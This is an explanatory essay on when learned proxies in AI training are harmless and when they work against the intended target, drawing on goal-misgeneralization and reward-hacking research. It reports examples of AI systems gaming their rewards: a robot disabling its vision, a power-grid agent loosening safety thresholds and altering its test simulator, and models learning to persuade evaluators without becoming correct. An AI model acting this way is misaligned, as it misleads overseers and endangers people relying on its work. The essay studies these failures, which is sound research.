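# When learned proxies are harmless and when they trade off against the intended target

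## What a learned proxy is and how it can part from its target

In machine learning, a learned proxy is something a trained system pursues in place of what its designers wanted, because the two were correlated during training. Some learned proxies are harmless, others waste effort, and some leave things worse than if the system had never been turned on. People also choose proxies deliberately. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* lists familiar examples, such as test scores for education and step counts for health. A learned proxy, however, arises from training without anyone choosing it, and the designers may not know it is there.

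Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Suppose engineers use this method to train a robot to keep an office clean, which is the intended target. Cleanliness is hard to measure, so they have a camera award a point each time a dirty patch disappears from view. That score is the proxy reward, which stands in for the target during training. After enough practice, the robot wipes every desk it can reach. It may be responding to dirt, or it may have learned to wipe whether or not there is dirt, in which case wiping is its learned proxy. If every desk is dusty, the robot behaves the same way in both cases, so an observer would need to see it at a clean desk to tell which it had learned.

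Here, words like "pursue" and "like" describe behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) treats a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal when it amounts to doing some task well, whether or not the system internally represents the goal or desires it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter definition, under which a system has an objective of its own only if it searches internally through possible actions or plans for those that score high on that objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't meet this definition, because it runs no search. The looser definition is usually enough for judging harm, since the same behaviour does the same damage with or without an internal search. The stricter one matters for prediction, because a system that searches can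 find ways of serving its proxy that never came up in training.

The same terms can also describe animals. Natural selection corresponds to training, reproductive fitness to the intended target, and an appetite for rich food to a learned proxy. Hubinger and colleagues use this comparison, but only as an analogy, and they do not expect it to hold up under intense scrutiny.

### Two routes to a learned proxy

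A system can end up with a learned proxy even when its reward was correct. The range of situations covered in training is called the training distribution. A situation is "out of distribution" when a change in the environment, called a distribution shift, takes it outside that range. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot that learned to clean in an office and then goes to work on a factory floor. Some shifts are less obvious. In a forum discussion titled *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, one participant imagines a new machine, with some AI of its own, arriving in a factory where a robot already works. An automatic check for unfamiliar scenes might classify the new machine as ordinary, even though the robot had never trained alongside another AI.

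Hubinger and colleagues use a toy case to show how a shift in environment exposes a proxy. An agent learns to navigate mazes and earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn exactly the same reward in training. If the agent is then placed in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may go to the doors, go to the red objects, or do nothing sensible.

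Shah and colleagues describe the general situation as two versions of a model that both score well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which version training produces depends on the learning method's built-in biases and on chance, such as the network's random starting values. This would be true even if the reward were flawless.

Only the agent that heads for the red objects shows goal misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) use the term for an agent that is trained on a reward R and then, when some aspect of the environment changes, earns little of R but still acts capably and appears to optimize a different reward R′. Their best-known agent was trained on game levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran to the far end anyway. An agent that is merely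 disoriented does not meet the definition, because it no longer acts capably. Shah and colleagues deliberately caused this kind of failure by flipping an agent's view upside down, after which it got stuck near the top of the map.

In the other case, the system learns the reward correctly, but the reward itself differs from the intended target. Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward in a way that fails that target. Amodei and colleagues give the example of an imaginary office robot rewarded for an environment free of messes. The robot might disable its own vision so that it finds no messes, or cover them with something it cannot see through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a real experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often.

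*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, under which a reward function is hackable if optimizing it can decrease the true reward. The book adds that most practical rewards are hackable to some degree by this definition. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes cases where the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing from cases where the rule is reasonable but the agent finds a glitch in the environment that lets it skip the task. It acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy, because the rules and the environment together specify the task.

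Hubinger and colleagues call the gap between the designers' intention and the training objective the outer alignment problem, and the gap between the training objective and the system's own objective the inner alignment problem. One system can have both problems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a case in which developers specify a goal imperfectly and their system also generalizes badly from it, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reproduces an example with both problems.

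The causes are harder to tell apart from behaviour alone than the definitions suggest. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching exercise set in a small simulated world with pits, varies only the reward for ending up in a pit. At +20, heading for the nearest pit is the best policy under the written reward, and the agent learned that policy in all ten runs. At +5, below the break-even point of about 7.8, it is no longer the best policy, but the agent still sought out a pit because it had not trained well enough to get past a convenient shortcut. The two agents look identical from outside, and *Q-Learning Lab* reports that the +5 agent was at first mistaken for a reward hacker. Telling them apart required working out the best possible policy under each written reward and comparing it with what the agent did, which is easy in a toy world but rarely possible elsewhere.

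### Three outcomes for the target

Neither route implies a particular amount of harm. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that misalignment in the usual sense, a goal that people did not intend or want, is too weak a premise to support a common argument that misalignment leads to catastrophe. One of its examples is an agent that was supposed to open chests but also took to collecting keys, which is a real failure of training but gives little cause for alarm.

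In the mildest case, pursuing the proxy causes no loss. The red-seeking agent will do as well as an agent that seeks doors in a thousand new mazes where the doors are still red and nothing else is. In a similar case, Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, with ten worked arithmetic examples, each with two unknown quantities that the model had to ask the user for. When then asked for 6 + 2, Gopher replied "What's 6?" and, once the user had told it, gave the correct answer, 8. The needless question didn't make the answer wrong, but it was a small loss because Shah and colleagues also wanted the model to bother the user as little as possible.

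A missed gain is more serious. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues trained an agent to move around a grid, where it earned 1 for each apple and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it. Shields earned nothing but protected it from monsters. The training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. When the agent then ran for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters, so its own success caused the distribution shift. It kept gathering shields even though there was nothing left to protect it from. It still collected apples, but fewer than an agent trained on long episodes.

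The worst outcome is that the target falls below the baseline, meaning how well it would fare if nobody used the system or trained it further. Shah and colleagues found a clear case in an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, the agent learned to follow a partner that knew the order. The researchers then swapped in a partner that always took a wrong order, and the agent followed it and accumulated negative reward, although it could observe the reward as it went. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. The agent's skill at getting past obstacles made the result worse, since a clumsier agent would have reached fewer wrong spheres. Langosco and colleagues conclude more generally that an agent capably pursuing a wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent agent risks only accidents.

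A learned proxy is harmless if pursuing it leaves the intended target no worse off in the situations under consideration, and it trades off against the target if pursuing it lowers the target in those situations. The missed gain could count as either, depending on whether "worse off" means worse than the best the system could have done or worse than having no system. Concrete cases can be just as hard to classify. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a robot whose learned proxy is the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. Given the chance, it scatters the dust again so that it can keep sweeping. Whether an office with this robot is worse off than one without it depends on how much of the day the dust spends on the floor and how dusty the office would have been anyway.

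### Two words that reassure too easily

A proxy that is "orthogonal" to the target is guaranteed to be harmless only if the word means that pursuing the proxy has no effect on the target. "Orthogonal" can also mean that the two are statistically unrelated, or that the system's aim takes no account of the target.

A correlation describes only the situations that were sampled. If the training office contained no vases, wiping and breakage were uncorrelated there, but that doesn't show what will happen when the robot encounters a vase. A positive correlation is no safer a guide. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even if a proxy M and its target V rise together in a reference set of situations, the policy with the highest expected M may not have the highest expected V. The paper also cautions that this doesn't mean every proxy becomes harmful or that optimizing a proxy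 harder always hurts.

An aim that ignores the target can also cause harm. Amodei and colleagues describe an agent rewarded only for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. The agent will probably knock the vase over, because the reward gives it no reason to go around. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, recall the common analogy of people who cut down a rainforest without meaning to harm the animals in it. They call a course of events "orthogonal" if it carries no information about human preferences, and they expect such a course to be typically far worse than the baseline. The present state of the world already suits people fairly well, partly because they have spent a long time arranging it, so a change made without regard to them will more often hurt than help.

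Showing that a learned proxy doesn't affect the intended target requires tracing what happens when the system pursues it. For example, a robot that wipes desks that are already clean would have no effect on the target if it works at night, has power and cloths to spare, and is near nothing breakable. The same robot might affect the target in another building where those conditions don't hold.

The word "benign" can also mislead. In 2018 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), called a failure benign when a system performs poorly because it does not know how to handle a novel situation. He called a failure malign when the system stays competent but uses its intelligence to pursue an unintended goal. A benign failure in this sense can still cause damage, as when a robot loses its bearings and drives into a glass door. The term also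 does not mean that the system's proxy is harmless. The agent that followed the wrong partner was fully competent, so its failure counts as malign.

The opening post of the forum discussion turned Christiano's account into the conjecture that an agent too far out of distribution to be aligned will not act intelligently either. If that held, learned proxies would be much less worrying. Christiano claimed only that any intelligent part of a model must have been doing something during training. Commenters accepted roughly that much but rejected the conjecture, because machinery that keeps working after a shift need not keep working towards the same goal. One cited the experiments on goal misgeneralization, while granting that they used toy environments. A single counterexample is enough to refute a conjecture this general, though, and the sphere-visiting agent is a good one.

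Judging a particular proxy means answering five questions, preferably in this order. Should one compare the result with the best the system could have done or with the baseline? Why did the proxy and the target go together in training, and will that reason still hold where the system will be deployed? Do the proxy and the target compete for time, energy or another limited resource? How much optimization pressure will there be, meaning how far and how hard will the system or its training push the proxy upwards? How does the system behave when tested in a distinguishing situation, where the best behaviour for the proxy is not the best for the target?

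## Decide what the proxy's cost is measured against

A learned proxy is harmful only relative to some alternative, and the choice of alternative can change the conclusion. Almost every proxy looks harmful when compared with the best result anyone could have achieved, including many that look useful when compared with leaving things alone.

People often confuse the two comparisons when they cite Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong separates two versions of the law in his forum post *The reverse Goodhart problem*. The first is that maximizing a proxy U raises the true goal V by less than maximizing V would. Armstrong calls this a tautology, since nothing can raise V more than maximizing V does (at best, the two tie). The second is that strongly maximizing U makes V rise more slowly and eventually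 fall. Whether this happens depends on U and V, and for some pairs it doesn't.

Armstrong proves this by constructing a new goal, V′ = 2U − V, from a pair in which U and V are nearly equal in familiar conditions but V eventually falls. In familiar conditions, V′ is also nearly equal to U. Wherever V drops below U by some amount, V′ rises above U by the same amount, so once V is falling, V′ climbs more than twice as fast as U. Anyone who cared about V′ and used U as a proxy would do better than they expected.

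Several commenters called this cheating because V′ has the proxy built into it. If GDP is the proxy for human flourishing, for example, V′ is twice GDP minus flourishing, which nobody wants. Armstrong replied that, given U, the two goals are almost equally hard to define, so something specific about human values must explain why people expect V to fall. Armstrong also gives a more natural example, in which someone cares about average welfare but maximizes the welfare of the worst-off person. If the minimum rises without limit, the average must too, although with limited resources it could fall along the way. The cheating objection is a good reason to doubt that lucky pairs are common, but it doesn't show that proxies in general end up lowering their targets. Anyone who claims that a particular proxy will do so still needs an argument about that proxy and its target.

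### The best possible result and the status quo

Neth defines a loss for each comparison. *Ideal proxy loss* is the highest achievable value of the target minus its value in the state that maximizes the proxy. *Actual proxy loss* is the target's value in the starting state minus its value in the state that maximizes the proxy. The ideal loss is never negative. It is also never smaller than the actual loss, because the starting state can't be better than the best achievable one. The actual loss can be negative, which means that maximizing the proxy raised the target above its starting value.

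In Neth's example, people care about two things, such as happiness (x) and beauty (y), and the target is x + y. Resources are limited, so 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20, and neither x nor y can be negative. Each extra unit of either one uses twice the resources of the unit before, so an even split is best. Then 2ˣ = 2ʸ = 10, so x and y are each about 3.32 and the total is about 6.64.

Now suppose beauty is hard to measure and an optimizer maximizes x alone. It drives y to 0. Since 2⁰ = 1, this leaves 19 for happiness, so x and the total are both about 4.25. The ideal proxy loss is about 2.40.

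The actual loss depends on the starting state. If the starting state was (3, 3), the target fell from 6 to 4.25, a loss of 1.75. If it was (2, 2), the target rose from 4 to 4.25, a gain of 0.25. The proxy, the final state and the ideal loss are the same in both cases.

Neth assumes nothing about the route between the two states. Suppose the optimizer raises x without reducing y while there are spare resources, then takes what it needs from y. From (3, 3), the total rises to about 6.58, then falls back to 6 at (4, 2). Raising x by the last quarter-unit reduces y by two units and brings the total down to 4.25. From (2, 2), the total rises from 4 to 6 at (4, 2), then loses most of that gain over the same final stretch. If the process stopped at (4, 2), there would be no loss relative to (3, 3) and a gain of 2 relative to (2, 2).

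The two losses matter for different decisions. Neth shows that it is worth giving up value to learn the real target and optimize that instead, as long as the amount given up doesn't exceed the ideal loss. In the example, a way of optimizing for beauty as well as happiness would be worth up to 2.40 units from either starting point. If the only choice is whether to run the existing optimizer, the actual loss is the relevant one. Neth also shows that each loss must be positive under certain conditions on how much the neglected features matter.

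An ideal loss alone is therefore evidence of a missed gain, not of damage. The agent that kept gathering needless shields only missed a gain, while the agent that followed the wrong partner did worse than if it had stood still.

### What would have happened otherwise

Neth's status quo is the state of the world at one moment, but the world keeps changing whether or not anyone switches a system on. Comparing the target with its starting state therefore attributes to the system gains or losses that would have happened without it.

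Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) ran into this problem in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* while designing penalties for agents that disturb their surroundings. The penalty grows with the distance between the current state and a baseline state, which the designers must choose. In one test environment, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, eating the sushi counts as irreversible damage, so the agent takes the sushi off the belt before the customer can eat it.

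Their alternative is an inaction baseline, the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing. This handles the sushi case but causes trouble in another test world, where a belt carries a vase towards a fall and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase departs from the baseline, and the agent puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. The fault is in the penalty, which treats every departure as bad. The inaction baseline gives the right answer for judging harm to the target, because an intact vase that would otherwise have broken is a gain.

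Krakovna and colleagues also consider a baseline that is updated at each step to what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. That removes the incentive to put the vase back. But if an agent sets a vase on the belt and it breaks several steps later, the breakage is by then part of the baseline, and a simple comparison won't detect it. A team that compares each new round of training only with the previous round can miss damage in the same way, if the damage takes longer than one round to show.

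"Doing nothing" needs a definition too. It can mean that nobody ever turned the system on, or that the system is running but takes no action. These have different results once people depend on the system. If a factory is built around a controller and the controller goes idle, the factory is worse off than if it had never had one. In medicine, the natural comparison is often a specific alternative. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm against a default action, such as a placebo when the question is what a drug did, or standard care when the question is whether a doctor was negligent.

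Their work also shows that an average can hide harm. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive, 30 percentage points above the untreated baseline. But half of the patients the second treatment kills, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it, while the first treatment kills nobody. A learned proxy can likewise beat the baseline on average but do much worse in a minority of cases. Anyone who calls a proxy harmless should say whether they mean on average or in each case. Checking each case is harder, because outcome statistics alone don't show which patients would have recovered untreated.

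### How far below the baseline

A broken vase and the collapse of a civilization both fall below the baseline, so the baseline alone doesn't show how bad an outcome is. Marklund and colleagues add a second reference point to provide a scale. Their *baseline value* is the designer's expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less, from the moment the agent becomes available if nobody deploys it. Their *orthogonal value* is the same total for a course of events that carries no information about the designer's preferences. Many courses of events fit that description, so they use the simplest, which is the one whose probabilities can be described by the shortest computer program.

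Performance V is then η-catastrophic, for a number η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value).

At η = 0, this includes any performance no better than the baseline, while at η = 1 the agent must have eliminated the entire gap between the two reference points.

Marklund and colleagues calculate both values for a toy world, a 48-by-48 grid with two randomly placed spots, one that the designer likes and one that the designer wants to avoid. A position unrelated to these preferences is as likely to be near one spot as the other, so the orthogonal value is 0. The baseline value is about 7.8. Roughly 4.1 of that comes from the world's good starting position, the result of earlier human effort, and 3.7 from people continuing to improve it. An agent that froze this world in its starting state would leave a value of about 4.1, which is no worse than on the first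 day but nearly half below the baseline.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the size of the drop with Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks. They imagine a human who has spent a long time building a city and may now bring in an AI to help. The game world has a billion cells, each of which can hold any of 440 kinds of block. If a random arrangement of blocks replaced the city, almost everything the player made would disappear, because hardly any of the possible arrangements contain a park or a usable building. The same would happen if every cell filled with air. A few symbols of code can describe either outcome, but a program that produced a city worth living in would have to specify a great deal about what people like.

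Events unrelated to human preferences therefore undo what people have built without replacing it with anything of similar value. Some features of the world suit people without anyone having built them. For example, because people evolved here, they want oxygen, which the air contains. Unrelated events are also very unlikely to produce the city the designer would hate most, in which every building looks like a giant spider. The orthogonal value is therefore still far better than what a capable and malicious agent would achieve.

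The argument depends on having something to lose. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that the gap reverses if the world starts out in a bad state and human activity makes it worse, but they consider such cases contrived. That seems right for human civilization as a whole, but such cases are less contrived when the target is narrow. If the target is a clean office, for example, and nobody has ever cleaned it, there is very little cleanliness to lose.

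Orthogonal value is a reference point on a scale, not a forecast of what a learned proxy will do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, used a different reference point, the result of competently pursuing a goal unrelated to human preferences. They later dropped it because it depended on what such an agent would actually bring about. The paper is still useful on the role of competence. A humanoid robot running an untrained network will probably just fall over and lie there, and a coding agent that makes random changes to a power grid's software would struggle to get even one accepted.

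In their hypothetical case, however, a capable agent runs the same grid, and its reward depends on having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and it alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The outage count falls while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. The outage count is related to how well a grid is run, and the baseline here, a grid managed by humans, is high. They also note that most examples of reward hacking in earlier research are benign, so the case illustrates how this harm can occur but is little evidence of how often it does.

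*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines catastrophe without a baseline. A catastrophe occurs if unlimited optimization of the agent's values would push expected human value to a fixed threshold or below. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a collision. The agent's values match theirs for the first three, but it values the collision at 1.0, so it would choose the collision. That outcome is clearly bad without a baseline, but milder outcomes are harder to judge by a fixed threshold. An agent that settles on the 0.7 setting has made things worse if the switches would otherwise have been at the 0.9 setting, and better if they would have been at 0.4.

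### Why "could it ever be hacked?" is too strict

It is tempting to avoid choosing a reference point at all and to ask whether improving the proxy could ever make the target worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned that question into mathematics. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π under two reward functions, the proxy and the true one. The pair is *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

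J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, switching from one policy to the other raises one reward and lowers the other. A tie on either reward doesn't count.

The paper illustrates the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy leaves out only the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer to have those two cleaned.

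Yet if nobody else cleans the house, a robot that cleans only the attic leaves its owner better off by 1. In Neth's terms, the ideal loss is 2 and the actual loss is −1. The pair counts as hackable only by comparison with two clean rooms that the owner was never going to get. If the owner used to clean the bedroom and kitchen but stops when the robot arrives, the actual loss becomes 1, even though the rewards and their hackability haven't changed.

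The test is also nearly impossible to pass. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may randomize), a pair is unhackable only if one reward is constant, so that every policy scores the same on it, or if the two rewards rank all policies in exactly the same order. The argument is short for policies that can remember a coin toss:

1. Suppose that neither reward is constant and the pair is unhackable. Then some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both.
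2. Toss a weighted coin at the start to decide which of those two to follow. As the weight changes, the expected score slides from worst to best under both rewards.
3. Any other policy ties with one of these mixtures under the proxy and with one under the true reward. If they were different mixtures, a mixture halfway between them would beat the policy on one reward and lose to it on the other, and the pair would be hackable.
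4. So they are the same mixture for every policy, and the two rewards agree on the whole ranking.

The result also holds for policies that react only to the current situation, though the proof is harder. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) explains why geometrically. From any policy, each reward has a direction of steepest improvement. Unless the two directions coincide, some small adjustment to the policy raises one reward and lowers the other. Considering only policies that come close to the best proxy score doesn't prevent this, because that set still leaves room for small adjustments. But for a finite set of policies, such as those that never randomize, every reward, apart from a degenerate case the paper identifies, has at least one unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it.

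Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts discrepancies of any size, and it counts policies that score badly on the proxy but well on the target. Such policies are rarely a concern because training is unlikely to find them. Their example is that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Showing that a proxy is hackable therefore shows little more than that it differs from the target. A constant reward, meanwhile, counts as unhackable against every target, although a system trained on one has no reason to do anything useful or avoid anything harmful.

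A more informative test compares only two policies. Marklund and colleagues describe a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a policy hacks a proxy if it scores higher than a chosen reference policy on the proxy but lower on the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) makes the same comparison within Skalse and colleagues' framework by limiting the set of policies to the best one for the proxy and a reference policy. The result depends on the reference. A system can do worse than an expert's policy and still do a lot of good. To show whether a learned proxy does harm, the reference has to be whatever would be used instead of the system. For the power grid agent, that is the people who ran the grid before it.

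## Find out why the proxy tracked the target in training

A proxy and its target can rise and fall together for different reasons, and the reason determines what will separate them. *The Inner Alignment Problem* (Hubinger et al., 2019) compares the robot that counts its sweeps of a dusty floor with another whose proxy is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. In an ordinary dusty office, both robots leave the floor clean.

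The two robots may behave differently when they have new options. The sweeping robot will scatter its dust again if it can. The vacuuming robot gains nothing by scattering dust, because that takes the dust out of the cleaner, but it may suck up the soil from a potted plant if there is one in the room. The two robots could have had identical training scores, so we need to know why each robot got its score to tell which new option to worry about.

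### The reason and the change that breaks it

The sweeping robot did well because its proxy, sweeping, caused the target, clean floors. Hubinger and colleagues call this *side-effect alignment*, which means that pursuing the proxy in the training environment directly raises the target as a side effect. In another of their examples with the same causal structure, the only way to turn on a lamp is to press a button, and the light comes on ten seconds later. An agent that wants button presses and an agent that wants light will both press the button as often as they can. The delay before the reward shows that the reward comes from the light, but training selects agents by their behaviour, which is the same for both.

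The agent that pursues button presses wastes its effort if the bulb burns out and fails to benefit if someone installs a better switch, but neither change makes the room darker than it would have been without the agent. The sweeping robot is more worrying because its proxy requires a dusty floor. Each time it sweeps, it leaves less dust to sweep next, so it benefits from making the floor dusty again.

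For the vacuuming robot, the target caused the proxy, because cleaning the floor put dust in the cleaner and the robot cleaned to get the dust. Hubinger and colleagues call this *instrumental alignment*. It lasts only while serving the target is the best way to raise the proxy, so any new shortcut can end it. The damage depends on the shortcut. If the robot finds a sack of dust in a cupboard, it just stops cleaning, but if it empties the plant pots, it may leave the office worse off than it would be without a robot.

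Both cases fit a more general pattern, in which some factor raises the proxy and the target together. That factor can be the proxy, the target or a third thing that causes both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of a common cause. Informative answers may tend to be longer and better, so a reward model (a network trained to score answers in place of a human) may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Selecting answers by those scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

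A correlation of this kind breaks when the system can raise the proxy without going through the common cause, as it easily can by adding words. The target may stay the same, in which case the system only wastes effort and the reader's time. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the same risk for agents that learn from reward, which may act on a variable that predicts something of interest without reliably causing it, and so perform worse than they could have.

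A proxy can also be a step towards the target, as collecting a key is a step towards opening a chest. Unlike the button, a key achieves nothing until someone uses it. The correlation therefore depends on the system going on to the next step, and it breaks if repeating or prolonging the current step scores higher than finishing.

Sometimes the proxy tracked the target only by coincidence. In the mazes where every door was red, the doors were red only because someone chose that colour, so any redecoration can separate the two. Knowing why they were correlated then doesn't help predict the harm, which depends on what else is red. A red cushion only sends the agent on a detour, but a red emergency stop in a factory could lead it to halt production for a day.

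Hubinger and colleagues add a case in which the proxy can stop tracking the target even if the surroundings stay the same. They imagine a cleaning robot whose goal is to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence and which wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. It cleans well until it learns that the dirt still exists. They call this *suboptimality alignment*, since the system serves the target only because of some defect in its reasoning. Testing the robot in many different buildings might never expose the problem, but improving its understanding of physics could.

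### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimizing a proxy can destroy its statistical relationship with the goal. The paper is mainly about people who choose a measure and act on it, but the same mechanisms apply to learned proxies.

In the *regressional* variant, the proxy equals the target plus random error. An employer who hires the applicant with the highest test score is selecting partly for ability and partly for luck on the day. The new employee will probably be less able than the score suggests, but still more able than an applicant chosen at random. This kind of proxy can be harmless, because selecting for it still raises the target, though by less than it raises the proxy.

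Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse a version of this case where the target and the error both follow bell curves. Suppose the two are independent, with a variance of 4 for the target and 1 for the error. Among outcomes whose proxy score exceeds a high threshold m, the expected target is about 0.8m, so it keeps growing as the threshold rises. But the correlation between proxy and target within that group shrinks towards zero, roughly as 4.5/m. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this *benign*. A team that sees the correlation fade among its best-scoring outcomes therefore can't conclude that further selection is hurting the target. The result can change if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are more common than under a bell curve.

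The *extremal* variant occurs when optimization pushes the proxy into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the relationship between wind speed and height, which changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Data from within that layer would not show the change. The target could do better or worse in the new range, so the proxy may stay harmless, but observations from the old range are no evidence that it will.

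The *causal* variant occurs when someone acts on a proxy and thereby breaks its relationship with the target. A teacher who changes the grades in the register makes them useless as a measure of learning but doesn't affect what the pupils have learned. If the teacher instead trains general test-taking skills, scores on two different tests may both rise while becoming less correlated with each other. Manheim and Garrabrant note that this doesn't necessarily make the overall outcome worse. A proxy can lose all its value as a measurement without harming the target, although people who still trust the grades may make bad decisions.

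In the *adversarial* variant, another agent with different goals exploits the proxy. The standard example, which may not be true, is that the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and India ended up with more cobras than before. This variant is the least reassuring of the four because the other agent is looking for ways to raise the proxy and has no reason to avoid those that damage the target. A capable system with a learned proxy can be in the same position as the cobra breeders.

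### When a means becomes an end

A small reward for an intermediate step might seem fairly safe. It should encourage a system to do a task roughly as a person would, and engineers often add such rewards because they speed up learning. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that it can be disastrous in an environment with only three states:

1. The *common state* has a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
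2. The *instrumental goal* has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
3. The *terminal goal* has a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the common state.

The designer wants the highest average reward per step over a long run. The best policy always tries to move on, which gives an average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, which gives an average of −1.

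With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a round trip lasts 102 steps on average, 100 of them spent waiting in the common state, and yields a reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the proxy reward is correct everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it gives 5 (M/20, the figure Marklund and colleagues use). Under the proxy, a round trip yields 105, or about 1.03 per step, but staying at the instrumental goal yields 5 per step. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore stays there, and its average true reward falls from 0.97 to −1 per step, which is below the 0 it would get by never leaving the common state.

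The change is abrupt. If the common state gives a reward of 0, the agent gets stuck once the proxy reward for the instrumental goal exceeds εM/(1 + ε), which is about 0.99 here. At a proxy reward of 0.9, the agent still moves on and earns the full 0.97, so the proxy does no harm even though it treats a cost as a benefit. At 1.0, the agent never leaves. We therefore can't infer much about the size of the loss from a small error in the reward.

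Marklund and colleagues trace the error to a confusion between reward and *value*. The value of a state is what an agent can expect to earn from there onwards, compared with its long-run average. A proxy *conflates* the two to degree β if, apart from scaling and an added constant, it equals

(1 − β) × reward + β × value.

In the numerical example, the instrumental goal has a reward of −1, but its value is about 97 higher than the common state's. The terminal goal is one step away from the instrumental goal, so its value is similar, about 99 higher than the common state's. A mixture of reward and value with slightly more than 2% value is enough to trap the agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, the agent ends up with −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

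This confusion can arise when a system learns its reward from human choices. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and care about health. A person comparing two short clips of a robot at work may prefer the one that ends in a more promising position. A common learning method assumes that the choice depends only on rewards earned during the clip, so it counts the promise of the final position as reward. If people choose this way between single steps from the same starting point, and unlimited data links all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

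Conflation is dangerous when the environment has both states with high reward that the agent can't visit often and states with high value but well-below-average reward that it can. In the example, raising ε to 0.5 would cut the average wait in the common state from 100 steps to 2. Staying at the instrumental goal would then be the better choice only if its reward were above 33. And if its true reward were close to the average, the agent would lose little reward by getting stuck there.

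Agents have got stuck in a similar way in computer games. Marklund and colleagues cite experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level, after which the game ends. Instead, it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The 2026 conference version of Marklund and colleagues' paper cites a video in which the proxy reward is high as the agent climbs, which suggests that the learned reward included some of the value of getting closer to the key. The agent missed a gain, but standing on a ladder carries no penalty like the −1 in the three-state example.

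Their hypothetical AI therapist could do more damage. It treats people with obsessive compulsive disorder by asking them to resist a compulsion, first for a minute and then for longer. Its reward function, learned from transcripts of professional therapy, gives credit for each short success but nothing more once the patient is cured. The therapist may therefore repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely. A patient who would otherwise have seen a competent human therapist would be worse off. Marklund and colleagues expect a well-intentioned provider to notice and fix this, but the system might then fixate on another intermediate step. They also acknowledge that their theorem covers only the three-state example, and that real learned rewards are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value.

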